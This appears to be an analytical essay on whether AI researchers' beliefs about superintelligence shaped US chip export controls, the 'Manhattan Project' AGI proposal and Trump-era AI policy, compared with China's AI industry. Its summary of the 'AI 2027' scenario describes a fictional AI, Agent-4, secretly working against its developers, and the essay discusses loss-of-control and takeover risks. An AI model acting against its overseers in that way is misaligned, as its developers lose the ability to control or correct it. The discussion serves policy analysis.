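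That is recognizably a safety researcher's argument, consistent with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a longer lead makes it easier to be cautious. Klein objected that trying to "choke off" chips was itself antagonistic and might make China a more intense competitor. Buchanan replied that refusing to sell the most advanced technology was not a declaration of war, though he accepted that China might see it differently.

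Later in 2025, however, Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". He said that when officials justified them, they talked about nuclear weapons and code-breaking before considering very powerful AI. His two accounts are compatible, since an official can expect AGI and also think a policy worthwhile without it. But he gave both years after the decision, so they are weaker evidence than a memo from 2021 would be. Buchanan now advises Anthropic, and Chhabra works there. The company supports export controls, so both men have a professional reason to defend the policy.

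McGuire's account is similar. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that officials theorized that the scaling laws would hold and AI would improve exponentially. Some were certain of it, while he thought it a strong possibility, but they all expected the controls to be worthwhile either way. The phrase "intelligence explosion" came from the host, Sebastian Mallaby, as he summarized the policy. McGuire agreed and began talking about chipmaking equipment. His own examples of what powerful AI would do were military logistics, battlefield decisions, autonomous weapons and hacking.

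Whether belief in powerful AI made the difference depends on how strong the other reasons for the controls were. Suppose the controls do the United States 10 units of harm through lost sales and diplomatic trouble, and bring an extra 100 units of benefit if AI becomes as powerful as the researchers expected. If the ordinary military benefit is 12, an official should support the controls even if certain that the researchers are wrong. If it is only 6, the official needs to give the researchers at least a 4 percent chance of being right. Buchanan and McGuire say they were in the first situation. In the second, they would have needed only a little of their colleagues' conviction to support the controls.

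### Huawei, industrial policy and Taiwan

The legal method came from the first Trump administration. In 2019 it barred the Chinese telecom company Huawei from buying American technology without a license, but suppliers avoided the ban by shipping goods from other countries. In 2020 it responded with a version of the foreign direct product rule that stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei. Trump's officials also put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on a trade blacklist and pressed the Netherlands not to sell China the most advanced chipmaking machines. McGuire says Biden's officials adapted the Huawei method, which had cut one company off from all chips, to block sales of certain chips to the whole of China.

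Industrial policy was another influence. In August 2022 Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research. Buchanan calls it a supply-chain policy that had nothing to do with AGI. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* treats the October controls as the next step in the same strategy of keeping US control over the points in the supply chain that China could not do without. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan said he felt he had to drive industrial policy, technology and competition with China personally.

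Military tension affected the timing. When House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan on August 2, 2022, China sent warships and almost two hundred aircraft near the island and fired missiles into the surrounding sea. A former official told The Wire China that this created an "enabling environment" for the controls. Biden had already approved the controls by early 2022, so the tension over the visit can't have been the reason for them. Officials also wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the H100, a powerful new chip that Nvidia was about to mass-produce.

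### What the researchers added

The goal of holding back China's chip industry and the legal tool for doing it both existed before the researchers entered government. Their own contribution was probably the choice of target. During the presidential transition, the new officials were told to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment. They extended the plan to AI chips, which surprised the industry. Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis called it "a strangling".

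The timing supports this. Biden approved the plan months before ChatGPT came out, so commercial excitement about chatbots can't have inspired it, though a group of people who understood the scaling laws could have. Yet Buchanan's own account shows that the right theory was not enough. He and his colleagues had written about the theory in 2019 and 2020, and it still took almost two years to get the rule through the government. At one meeting, somebody addressed him as "Professor Buchanan" and told him that he had worked out the theory but the people in the room were dealing with practice.

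The limits of the policy also count against the idea that AGI dominated the decision. A government that thought second place in AI was worthless should have accepted almost any consequence to stop China. Biden instead told his staff to "be surgical", and Sullivan considered how China might retaliate. Chinese companies could still train models on American chips by renting them over the internet. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for China and sold them for about a year before officials banned those too. Buchanan wanted a more aggressive policy, but Sullivan had to weigh other concerns.

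Without the researchers, the United States would probably still have restricted chipmaking equipment, given its earlier restrictions on Huawei and SMIC. Controls on AI chips might not have come until ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to the technology. If so, the researchers brought an important security measure forward by months or perhaps a couple of years, and made it better informed.

### Why the government accepted the threat

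According to securitization theory, a claim that something is a threat succeeds only if people with the power to act accept it. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) applies the theory to AI and argues that commercial interests and good practical experience with a foreign supplier can make an audience resist such claims. An audience accepts a claim more easily if the speaker has authority and the new threat resembles one the audience already fears.

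By 2022 the researchers were White House officials with Sullivan's support, and the government they were addressing already regarded Chinese technology companies as a danger. Sullivan had co-written an essay in 2019 declaring that the era of engagement with China was over. The restrictions on Huawei had accustomed officials to cutting off a Chinese company's chips. Both parties in Congress welcomed the new controls, and Republicans soon demanded more. The researchers only had to show that chips mattered to a rivalry their audience already took seriously, without persuading anyone that superintelligence was coming.

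Others were harder to convince. Nvidia said its chips were no more of a security threat than airliners or pickup trucks. The Netherlands and Japan reluctantly agreed in January 2023 to add their own controls. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor of technology policy at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan mainly wanted to keep China from developing military AI, but that its government could also accept lost profits more easily than a conflict with the United States. An ally can therefore adopt controls without fully sharing the fear that led to them.

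Acceptance can also be temporary. By 2025 AI was far more capable than in 2022 and many more people in Washington were talking about AGI, yet Trump let Nvidia sell China the H20, a previously banned chip, in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Sullivan thinks Trump sees China in economic rather than strategic terms.

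## "Situational Awareness", "AI 2027" and US government policy

The Commerce Department did not mention superintelligence when it explained the October 2022 chip controls. By the spring of 2025, two former OpenAI researchers had brought the idea to a much wider audience, including the US vice president. Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essay series "Situational Awareness" in June 2024, and Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. Both describe an intelligence explosion within a few years. "Situational Awareness" argues that the United States should reach superintelligence first, while "AI 2027" depicts a race that ends in disaster.

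### What the two texts predict

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, according to Aalborg University, whose reading list on AI governance includes his essay "Situational Awareness". He later founded an investment fund. In the essay, he argued that AGI would arrive by about 2027 and that automated researchers would then make a decade of progress in a year or less. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) questions the assumptions behind the 2027 date.

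Bmann Consulting's *Situational Awareness* reproduces Aschenbrenner's chapter summaries. He accuses the leading labs of handing the secrets of AGI to China's Communist Party "on a silver platter", and calls for an immense effort to protect those secrets. He expects the United States to increase its electricity production by tens of percent. He also wants the government to take over the leading AI labs because, he argues, superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage.

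Aschenbrenner also warns that nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people, and that failure could easily be catastrophic. But he thinks the problem is solvable, and one of his headings calls a healthy lead "decisive for safety", since a country two years ahead of its rival can spend some of that time on precautions. He therefore treats the danger of AI as a further reason to be first.

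"AI 2027" is a story told month by month. It draws on trends, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI, according to its own summary, which Manuel reproduces in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI agents that speed up its own research. In February 2027 China steals one of them, Agent-2, and the race between the two countries intensifies. Later that year OpenBrain's staff find signs that a newer system, Agent-4, is working against them, and the company must decide whether to slow down.

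"AI 2027" has two endings, which Rodriguez and Cox sum up as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The second ending, in which OpenBrain slows down, also involves little cooperation. The president uses emergency powers to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

Kokotajlo's group said in a footnote that they hoped the scenario would not happen and were not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. They published their recommendation in 2026, in a sequel called "AI 2040: Plan A", where the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and check each other's compliance, which delays superintelligence until 2040.

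### The call for a "Manhattan Project-like" program

On November 19, 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The proposal sounded much like the essay. It was the first of the Commission's 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The Commission also wanted the Pentagon to give the project priority, but it proposed no particular investments. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the evidence for the recommendation threadbare.

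In comments on the forum post *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, some readers suspected that the Commission had got the idea from Aschenbrenner, but they offered no evidence. One thought that Ivanka Trump, the president-elect's daughter, might have done more for his essay's ideas by sharing it on social media, though her post doesn't show whether the commissioners read it.

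The comparison with the Manhattan Project was also much older than the essay. Altman had used it with Musk in 2015 and with US intelligence officials in 2017. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a program might work, says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years and that Aschenbrenner took it into the mainstream. This account of his contribution is plausible. A commission can more easily recommend an idea that important people are already discussing, even if its members first heard it elsewhere.

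Two commissioners gave reasons that do not depend on an intelligence explosion and could apply in much the same way to jet engines or satellites. Jacob Helberg told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power (Martina and Tong, 2024). In Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Michael Kuiken said that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to be the first mover. He imagined the government signing contracts with AI companies, and mentioned the space race and the Apollo program.

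Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the US military. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* reports that he suggested easing the rules for building data centers, and that OpenAI was also asking for more government investment. Helberg may have been sincere, but an AGI program had supporters who stood to gain from it whether or not superintelligence was near.

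The essay came before the recommendation and resembled it, so it could have influenced the Commission, but nobody has produced anything close to conclusive evidence that it did. The Commission can only advise, and its proposal did not immediately change what the government was doing. A month later, Katzke and Futerman (2024) wrote in *The Manhattan Trap* that the Manhattan Project view was gaining influence but had not yet done much to change US military or industrial policy. They thought most American politicians still wanted a general technological lead over China, which is possible without a race to superintelligence.

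### Stargate, the Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

On January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration, Donald Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle as they announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers over four years. Aschenbrenner had predicted spending on this scale, so the announcement made him look well informed. But private companies had designed the project and planned to pay for it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that OpenAI had already shown the Biden White House plans for a five-gigawatt data center, which it thought could cost $100 billion. OpenAI needed computing power and Trump liked announcing investments, which gave them enough reason to appear together.

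Two days later Trump signed an order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told his staff to write a plan for doing so. The White House published it in July as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. *Winning the Race* argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. It therefore called for American companies to export AI systems and chips to allies, and for fewer regulations at home. It also recommended research on understanding and controlling AI, which safety researchers had long requested.

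The plan's policies fit David Sacks's idea of winning, a world that runs on American technology, better than the idea of a decisive prize that its title could suggest. A government that expected an intelligence explosion within two years would have little reason to care about market share abroad. It would be more likely to keep its best chips at home and guard the labs, as Aschenbrenner had urged.

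The Genesis Mission borrowed the Manhattan Project comparison more directly. Trump's November 2025 order compared the effort's urgency and ambition to those of the wartime bomb program, and directed the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research. The purpose was to speed up scientific discovery in fields such as energy and materials. The Commission had asked for a program to acquire AGI, so the shared comparison does not show that the government adopted its proposal.

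In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compares the forecasts in "Situational Awareness" with later events and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected officials to treat AI as a security emergency, but they made commercial deals and loosened export controls. If the essay had been steering the government, its predictions about the government should have been more accurate.

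### What JD Vance took from "AI 2027"

Vice President JD Vance is the best-documented reader of either text in government. In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for The New York Times, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Vance later told Douthat that he had "actually read the paper of the guy that you had on". When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know. He worried that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

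The critic quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* thinks this answer shows that the scenario failed. The critic says most readers take it as a cautionary tale about competition with China, and only people who already care about AI safety notice the other warning. The critic blames the storytelling. Scott Alexander, who had earlier argued that most technologies aren't races, rewrote the scenario to make it more entertaining, and the contest with China became its main plot. In the story, Chinese AI is always dangerous while American AI might be safe, so readers can easily conclude that safety and an American victory are the same thing.

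One could reply to the critic that Vance's answer was a remarkable success for a single piece of writing. The vice president did not dismiss the idea of a pause and seemed to understand why someone might want one. American policymakers had been competing with China for more than a decade, and their usual response to any new technology was "we must beat China".

The dates support that reply. Abiri quotes Vance warning in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry" and that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armed forces. "AI 2027" appeared in April, so it can't have given Vance his fear of China, although it may have strengthened that fear or made him think about a pause for the first time. Reading it didn't turn him against racing either. In a radio interview reported in The Blaze's *'Full pedal to the metal'*, he called AI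 dominance critical for military defense.

Other readers took the opposite lesson from the same texts. Abiri cites "AI 2027" as a reason for more regulation, because in the story the two countries have less room to negotiate as they speed up. Katzke and Futerman begin from Aschenbrenner's claim of a decisive military advantage and conclude that the United States should seek a treaty. So readers can separate the premise from the warning, and what they keep seems to depend largely on what they already believed. These are only a few readers, though, and they were not randomly assigned the texts.

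A person can also fully accept the warning and still choose to race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they think Chinese superintelligence would be just as bad as losing control of their own, building it is the less dangerous choice. Vance's worry about a pause has this form. Another warning would persuade a leader who reasons this way to stop only if it raised their estimate of the risk of losing control above 20 percent. Evidence that China would also stop could change the decision even if that estimate stayed the same.

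### "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating on the racers' own assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which would require a sudden jump in capability and a way to defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman do not claim that either assumption is true.

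If both are true, China would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence and would have reason to sabotage it, or even attack its data centers, before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid this. China might not know what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no rival to race against. The United States might keep the project secret, but that is unlikely to work when the project needs huge data centers. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close, and the Americans would not have the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety.

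The other two dangers, losing control of the system and a coup at home, do not depend on war. Only very rapid progress could produce a decisive advantage, and rapid progress would leave little time to learn how to control the system. If the United States did keep control, a handful of people would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. A project meant to protect democracy from China might therefore destroy it in the United States. In the earlier example, American leaders would do better to hold back if these dangers added more than 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster from building superintelligence.

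Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does. They illustrate it with the following payoffs for each state.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

If *q* is the probability that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *q* is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. Inspections would not need to be perfect to give each side that much confidence. Katzke and Futerman think satellites could spot the necessary data centers, but they accept that detection would be harder if developers could train superintelligence with less computing power or spread the work across many sites.

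The result depends heavily on the value of being the only one to race, which the table sets at 2. If it were 8, a state would need to be more than 33 percent confident in its rival's restraint to hold back. If it were 12, each state would do better by racing whatever the other did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. The main question is therefore whether a lone winner would be better off than under mutual restraint. Aschenbrenner thinks a country with a healthy lead could manage the danger. Katzke and Futerman think that war, loss of control or tyranny would probably spoil the victory.

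Other critics object to the description of the race itself. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* says that Aschenbrenner's account, presented as a neutral description of the world, makes the dangerous rivalry it describes more likely. It draws on the work of Nathan Sears, who found that governments facing threats to all of humanity have tended to treat them as threats to the nation, and so failed to remove them. In 2026 a guest on The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* said that "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027" both "hyperstition" the race, meaning that they help make it real by describing it. The idea is reasonable, but the record from Washington offers only weak support for it.

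### The race as an argument against regulation

Officials and executives have practical reasons to talk about a race. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the doctrine that a country should put off safety rules until it has beaten its rivals. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without "European-style regulations". That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, after supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The ban did not become law.

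AI companies made similar arguments when the White House sought suggestions for its Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said state rules could weaken the economy and national security. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models. Both companies would have saved money and trouble if the government had agreed.

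A company can believe an argument that benefits it, so it is more revealing when someone keeps using the argument after the subject has changed. In 2018, when the US Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about privacy, his notes said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The threat to his business then was antitrust law, not superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues report that in August 2026 he was still calling for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

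People use race language to argue for quite different policies. Anthropic also spoke of American dominance in its suggestions for the Action Plan, and asked the government to remove barriers to using AI quickly. But it wanted officials to be able to test any powerful AI system for dangers to national security. Some Democrats in Congress argued that good safety rules would help the United States stay ahead. Since people who want more oversight and people who want less both appeal to the race, their disagreement probably comes from something else.

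The demand for such language is also older than the safety researchers. The AI Now Institute describes a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a program to make general advances in AI. Its supporters hoped for new weapons and business opportunities, and feared that Japan would dominate the field. The program failed, but fear of a rival and hope of profit had produced a government AI race about thirty years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

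If officials and companies want a story about a race before they read any researcher's work, then researchers mostly give them better words for it. "AGI", "superintelligence" and a date such as 2027 make an old argument sound more urgent. This may still matter, because urgency can change the result of a vote. But without those words, companies would still want to avoid regulation and the government would still want to stay ahead of China.

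The theory of an intelligence explosion may be a more important contribution by researchers to the argument against regulation, because it gives a reason to think that even a short lead could be decisive. Abiri points out that giving up safety rules for speed makes sense only if speed produces a lasting lead, and AI leads have tended to be short. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. A lead of a few months is a poor reason to give up protections unless those months are decisive. Abiri accepts that the case for sacrificing regulation is strongest, though also most speculative, when it concerns AGI.

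The critics would have much better evidence if an official had blocked a safety rule because they believed an intelligence explosion was near. Trump's version of the argument in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", didn't mention an intelligence explosion.

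## China's AI industry as a comparison

If belief in an intelligence explosion drives the AI race, a country whose leaders rarely mention one should compete differently. China is the obvious comparison because its companies build some of the world's best AI models, and its government has written a great deal about AI but very little about AGI.

### How much Chinese policy mentions AGI

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan in July 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT was released. According to ChinAI Archive, the plan called for China to keep pace with the leading AI countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, with core AI industries producing more than 1 trillion yuan.

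The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (August 2025), known as the "AI Plus" policy, calls for the use of AI in farming, teaching, elder care, city planning and many other activities. Its targets are a penetration rate for smart devices and AI agents above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. The policy does not mention AGI, and neither did President Xi Jinping at a special Politburo session on AI in 2025, according to the site Personal Learnings.

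China's five-year plan of March 2026, which sets priorities through 2030, mentions AGI. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) reports that the draft said China would "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the phrase takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages.

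Even that half-sentence is ambiguous, because the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI in the American sense or "general-purpose AI", a system that can do many different tasks. Another contributor to the discussion replies that, whatever the translation, a five-year plan matters more than earlier documents because its priorities usually affect which provincial leaders get promoted.

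Some analysts think the contrast with the United States is exaggerated. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that the Chinese government has pursued artificial general intelligence (AGI) since 2017 and now organizes state institutions, elite laboratories and companies around it. Researchers at CSET agree that China is ahead in spreading AI through society, but deny that this has led it to give AGI less weight. The government could also be keeping its intentions secret, but its public priorities would be strange if Chinese leaders expected AI to start improving itself within a few years. In December 2026, Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* quoted a planning official who named mining, work at heights and disaster response as priorities for AI Plus.

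The two governments again used different terms after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and China an "AI" dialogue. The difference is poor evidence of different beliefs, because Trump now calls all AI "super intelligence".

### Measuring the language of official texts

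Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, counted how often terms appeared together within a moving 15-word window in official AI documents from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They then gave each pair a score, which is 0 if the terms appear together as often as chance would predict and 1 if neither ever appears without the other.

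For example, suppose that "safety" appears in 100 of 1,000 windows, "health" in 50, and both in 25. We would expect both words in 5 windows by chance, so they appear together five times as often as expected. The score is log₂(5) divided by −log₂(0.025), or about 0.44.

The following table shows the term most closely tied to "safety" in each group of texts. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security.

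| Texts | Closest term | Score | Windows with the term that also contain "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health | 0.52 | 715 of 975 |
| United States | Robustness | 0.38 | 14 of 15 |
| China | Stability | 0.24 | 128 of 135 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that European officials treat AI as a product to certify, American officials treat it as a system to make reliable, and Chinese officials treat it as infrastructure to control for the sake of social order. The evidence for the American result is the weakest, because a single mention of a word falls inside 15 successive windows, so the link between safety and robustness seems to rest on one sentence.

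The study did not set out to measure talk of a race. Neither AGI nor superintelligence is among the roughly 50 terms that Guo and Zhang analyzed for each government, even though American companies talked about AGI constantly at the time, so the terms' absence from the Chinese list is not evidence that Chinese officials ignore superintelligence. The one American document that Guo and Zhang name is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Their results are therefore better evidence of how regulators define safety than of what leaders hope to win.

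China's 2026 five-year plan describes "fierce international competition" and uses military metaphors about storming fortified positions. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa finds this language strikingly similar to that of Trump's AI Action Plan. He counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous five-year plan. Chinese officials adopted the language of rivalry while giving AGI half a sentence, which supports the claim that states seek the lead in any general-purpose technology.

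### Price cuts, free models and share sales

Chinese AI companies compete fiercely on price. In May 2024 DeepSeek, a small laboratory owned by a hedge fund, released a model that cost about 1 yuan ($0.14) per million input tokens, the word fragments that models process. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, soon offered a similarly cheap model. Alibaba cut some prices by as much as 97 percent, and Baidu made two of its models free within hours. In July DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that his company still made a small profit at its price. He said he had not expected larger companies to follow, because he thought they would lose money.

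Price cuts like these are normal when several companies sell similar products. A company that expected one winner to take everything might also sell at a loss to gain users, so the cuts alone don't reveal what the executives believed. But the same companies let anyone download many of their best models. That makes sense for a company that wants developers to build on its technology or needs to win customers from better-known American rivals. It would be an odd choice for a company that thought its model was the key to dominating the world.

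The government encourages this openness. In the AI Plus policy, it promises to support open-source AI and suggests that universities give students course credit for contributing to it. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to do the opposite and guard its labs' secrets.

Chinese companies also need investors. Around the turn of 2026, chip designers including Biren and Moore Threads went public in Shanghai or Hong Kong, as did the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax. Zhipu describes its work in terms of AGI. In January 2026, Zhipu and Tsinghua University held the AGI-Next summit in Beijing, where leading researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and the start-up Moonshot AI also spoke, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

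The term "AGI" does not always mean much in China. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that jokes about the hype by advertising itself as "all about bubbles". Qian treats AGI there as a business buzzword and advises anyone who asks whether China takes AGI seriously to specify what they mean by "AGI" and which people they mean by "China".

### Money and computing power

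China's private AI companies work with far less money than their American rivals. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. These figures exclude most government support and what large companies spend from their own profits. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years, but Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in one financial year.

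Chinese banks also provide funding. Their loans to small and medium technology companies reached 3.63 trillion yuan (about $500 billion) by the end of 2025, according to the analyst Paul Triolo in DigiChina's forum. Only part of this went to AI, and because banks want to be repaid, they usually prefer businesses with customers to those with distant research goals.

The difference in computing power is also large. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the machines they identified, and China 15 percent. They could identify only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers, so these shares are rough.

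| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $109 billion | $9 billion |
| Share of identified AI supercomputing power, 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| Cloud computing utilization rate, as given in early 2026 | About 60% | About 28% |
| Cities with commercial robotaxis, as given in early 2026 | 6 | More than 20 |

The last two rows, from DigiChina's forum, describe a strength and a weakness in China's use of technology. The law professor Angela Zhang attributes China's lead in robotaxis to a government that can change laws, grant permits and run local trials together once it decides an industry is strategic. China's low use of cloud services, however, leaves scarce AI chips scattered among many small data centers that use them inefficiently.

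China is trying to replace the American chips it cannot buy. At a Shanghai conference in the summer of 2026, Huawei presented a system that links 8,192 of its own chips to compensate for each chip's weakness. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) calls this approach expensive but workable for training models, and much less effective at making them cheaper to run. Chinese engineers also have to spend time adapting their models to domestic chips.

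### Ding's theory of national power

Chinese policy closely fits a theory in Jeffrey Ding's 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding argues that general-purpose technologies give the advantage to the country that spreads them most widely, because their largest benefits arrive over decades, as ordinary businesses reorganize their work around them. Many accounts of economic history hold instead that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits before others catch up.

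In one of Ding's examples, Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more from machine tools and interchangeable parts because it used them across its manufacturing industries and trained many ordinary engineers to work with them. In another, Japan excelled at making electronics in the late twentieth century but did not overtake the United States, which used computers in more of its economy.

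A calculation with invented numbers shows why being first may matter less than wide use. Suppose AI raises output by 10 percent wherever people use it. Country A starts using AI at once but only in 30 percent of its economy, so it gains 3 percent of a year's output annually. Country B starts two years later but uses AI in 60 percent of its economy, so it gains 6 percent annually. After four years, each has gained a total of 12 percent of a year's output, and from then on B is ahead.

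If Ding is right, gaining a short lead in building AI is a poor reason to take risks. But the theory assumes that rivals can obtain the technology and that it has time to spread. In a fast intelligence explosion, A's two-year lead might let it build systems that B could never match. Ding's historical cases can't rule this out, because no earlier technology improved itself.

The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* identifies the same priority in the 2026 plan, which treats AI as a general-purpose technology to deploy widely. But the plan may not be enough to achieve this. Chinese planners have long worried that companies fail to use discoveries made in universities, and the translator Ben Murphy argues in DigiChina's forum that the new plan's emphasis on this problem shows it is getting worse. The government says AI's penetration rate in key industries already exceeds 80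 percent, according to Xinhua. Without a definition of penetration, this could include both a factory that has reorganized its production around AI and one whose office staff occasionally use a chatbot.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that American talk of a race with China has centered on building models, with no matching rush to adopt them carelessly. They find this somewhat reassuring because they expect most of the danger to come from how people use AI, and organizations can still be cautious in how they use it.

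Their description fits the American labs and the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, but it fits Trump's Action Plan less well because the plan also promotes adoption. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about where the danger lies, China's adoption targets could create a risky race of their own. An official who has to show that 90 percent of some group uses AI agents has a reason to approve them before anyone knows how they fail. In its AI Plus policy, the Chinese government asks for better systems for tolerating errors in new uses of AI, but also for stronger security assessments.

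### What kind of race each cause predicts

Commerce, investors, state rivalry and belief in a decisive prize should leave different signs.

| Cause | What it should produce | Signs in China |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for customers | Lower prices, frequent releases, AI added to existing products | Strong |
| Investors' expectations | Share sales, ambitious claims about future technology | Strong since late 2025 |
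| State rivalry over a general-purpose technology | Adoption targets, support for domestic chips and training | Strong |
| Belief in a decisive prize | Most resources devoted to the most advanced models, secrecy, acceptance of serious danger to be first | Weak in public |

DeepSeek's success gave the Chinese government a chance to change course. ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?* presents a debate between someone who believes China is racing and a skeptic. The believer can point to the high-level meetings and new investment that followed DeepSeek's rise. But Xi did not combine the country's chips and researchers in a single AGI project. Companies instead added DeepSeek's models to products from the messaging app WeChat to air conditioners.

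China also shows that a race can be wasteful even when no theory of superintelligence drives it. Local governments hurried to build data centers to meet targets, often without checking whether there was enough electricity or demand, according to Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China. The officials were competing for promotion, and belief in a decisive prize had little to do with it. The central government is now trying to restrain them.

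The evidence from China is strongest for the causes named in the usual reply to the critics. This supports the reply's claim that competition would exist without much official talk of an intelligence explosion. The Chinese case also supports the critics on a narrower point, because the kind of race they fear most, in which leaders accept serious danger to reach superintelligence first, is harder to find where such talk is rare.

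### Why China is not a clean test

Chinese companies are a fair comparison only if they are free of the ideas whose effect we want to measure, and some of their leaders clearly are not. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, told 36Kr in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. In a 2023 interview, he attributed his interest to curiosity about what AI could do. He may have arrived at the goal of AGI without reading any warnings about superintelligence, but he runs one of China's most influential AI companies and shares the ambition of OpenAI's founders. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025 and described superintelligence as the ultimate aim.

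Chinese companies also respond to American ones. Baidu presented its chatbot four months after ChatGPT appeared, and Tencent's lead AI researcher at the AGI-Next summit had come from OpenAI. So if safety researchers helped speed up the American labs, they also indirectly sped up the Chinese labs trying to catch up. The comparison would then make framing look less important than it was.

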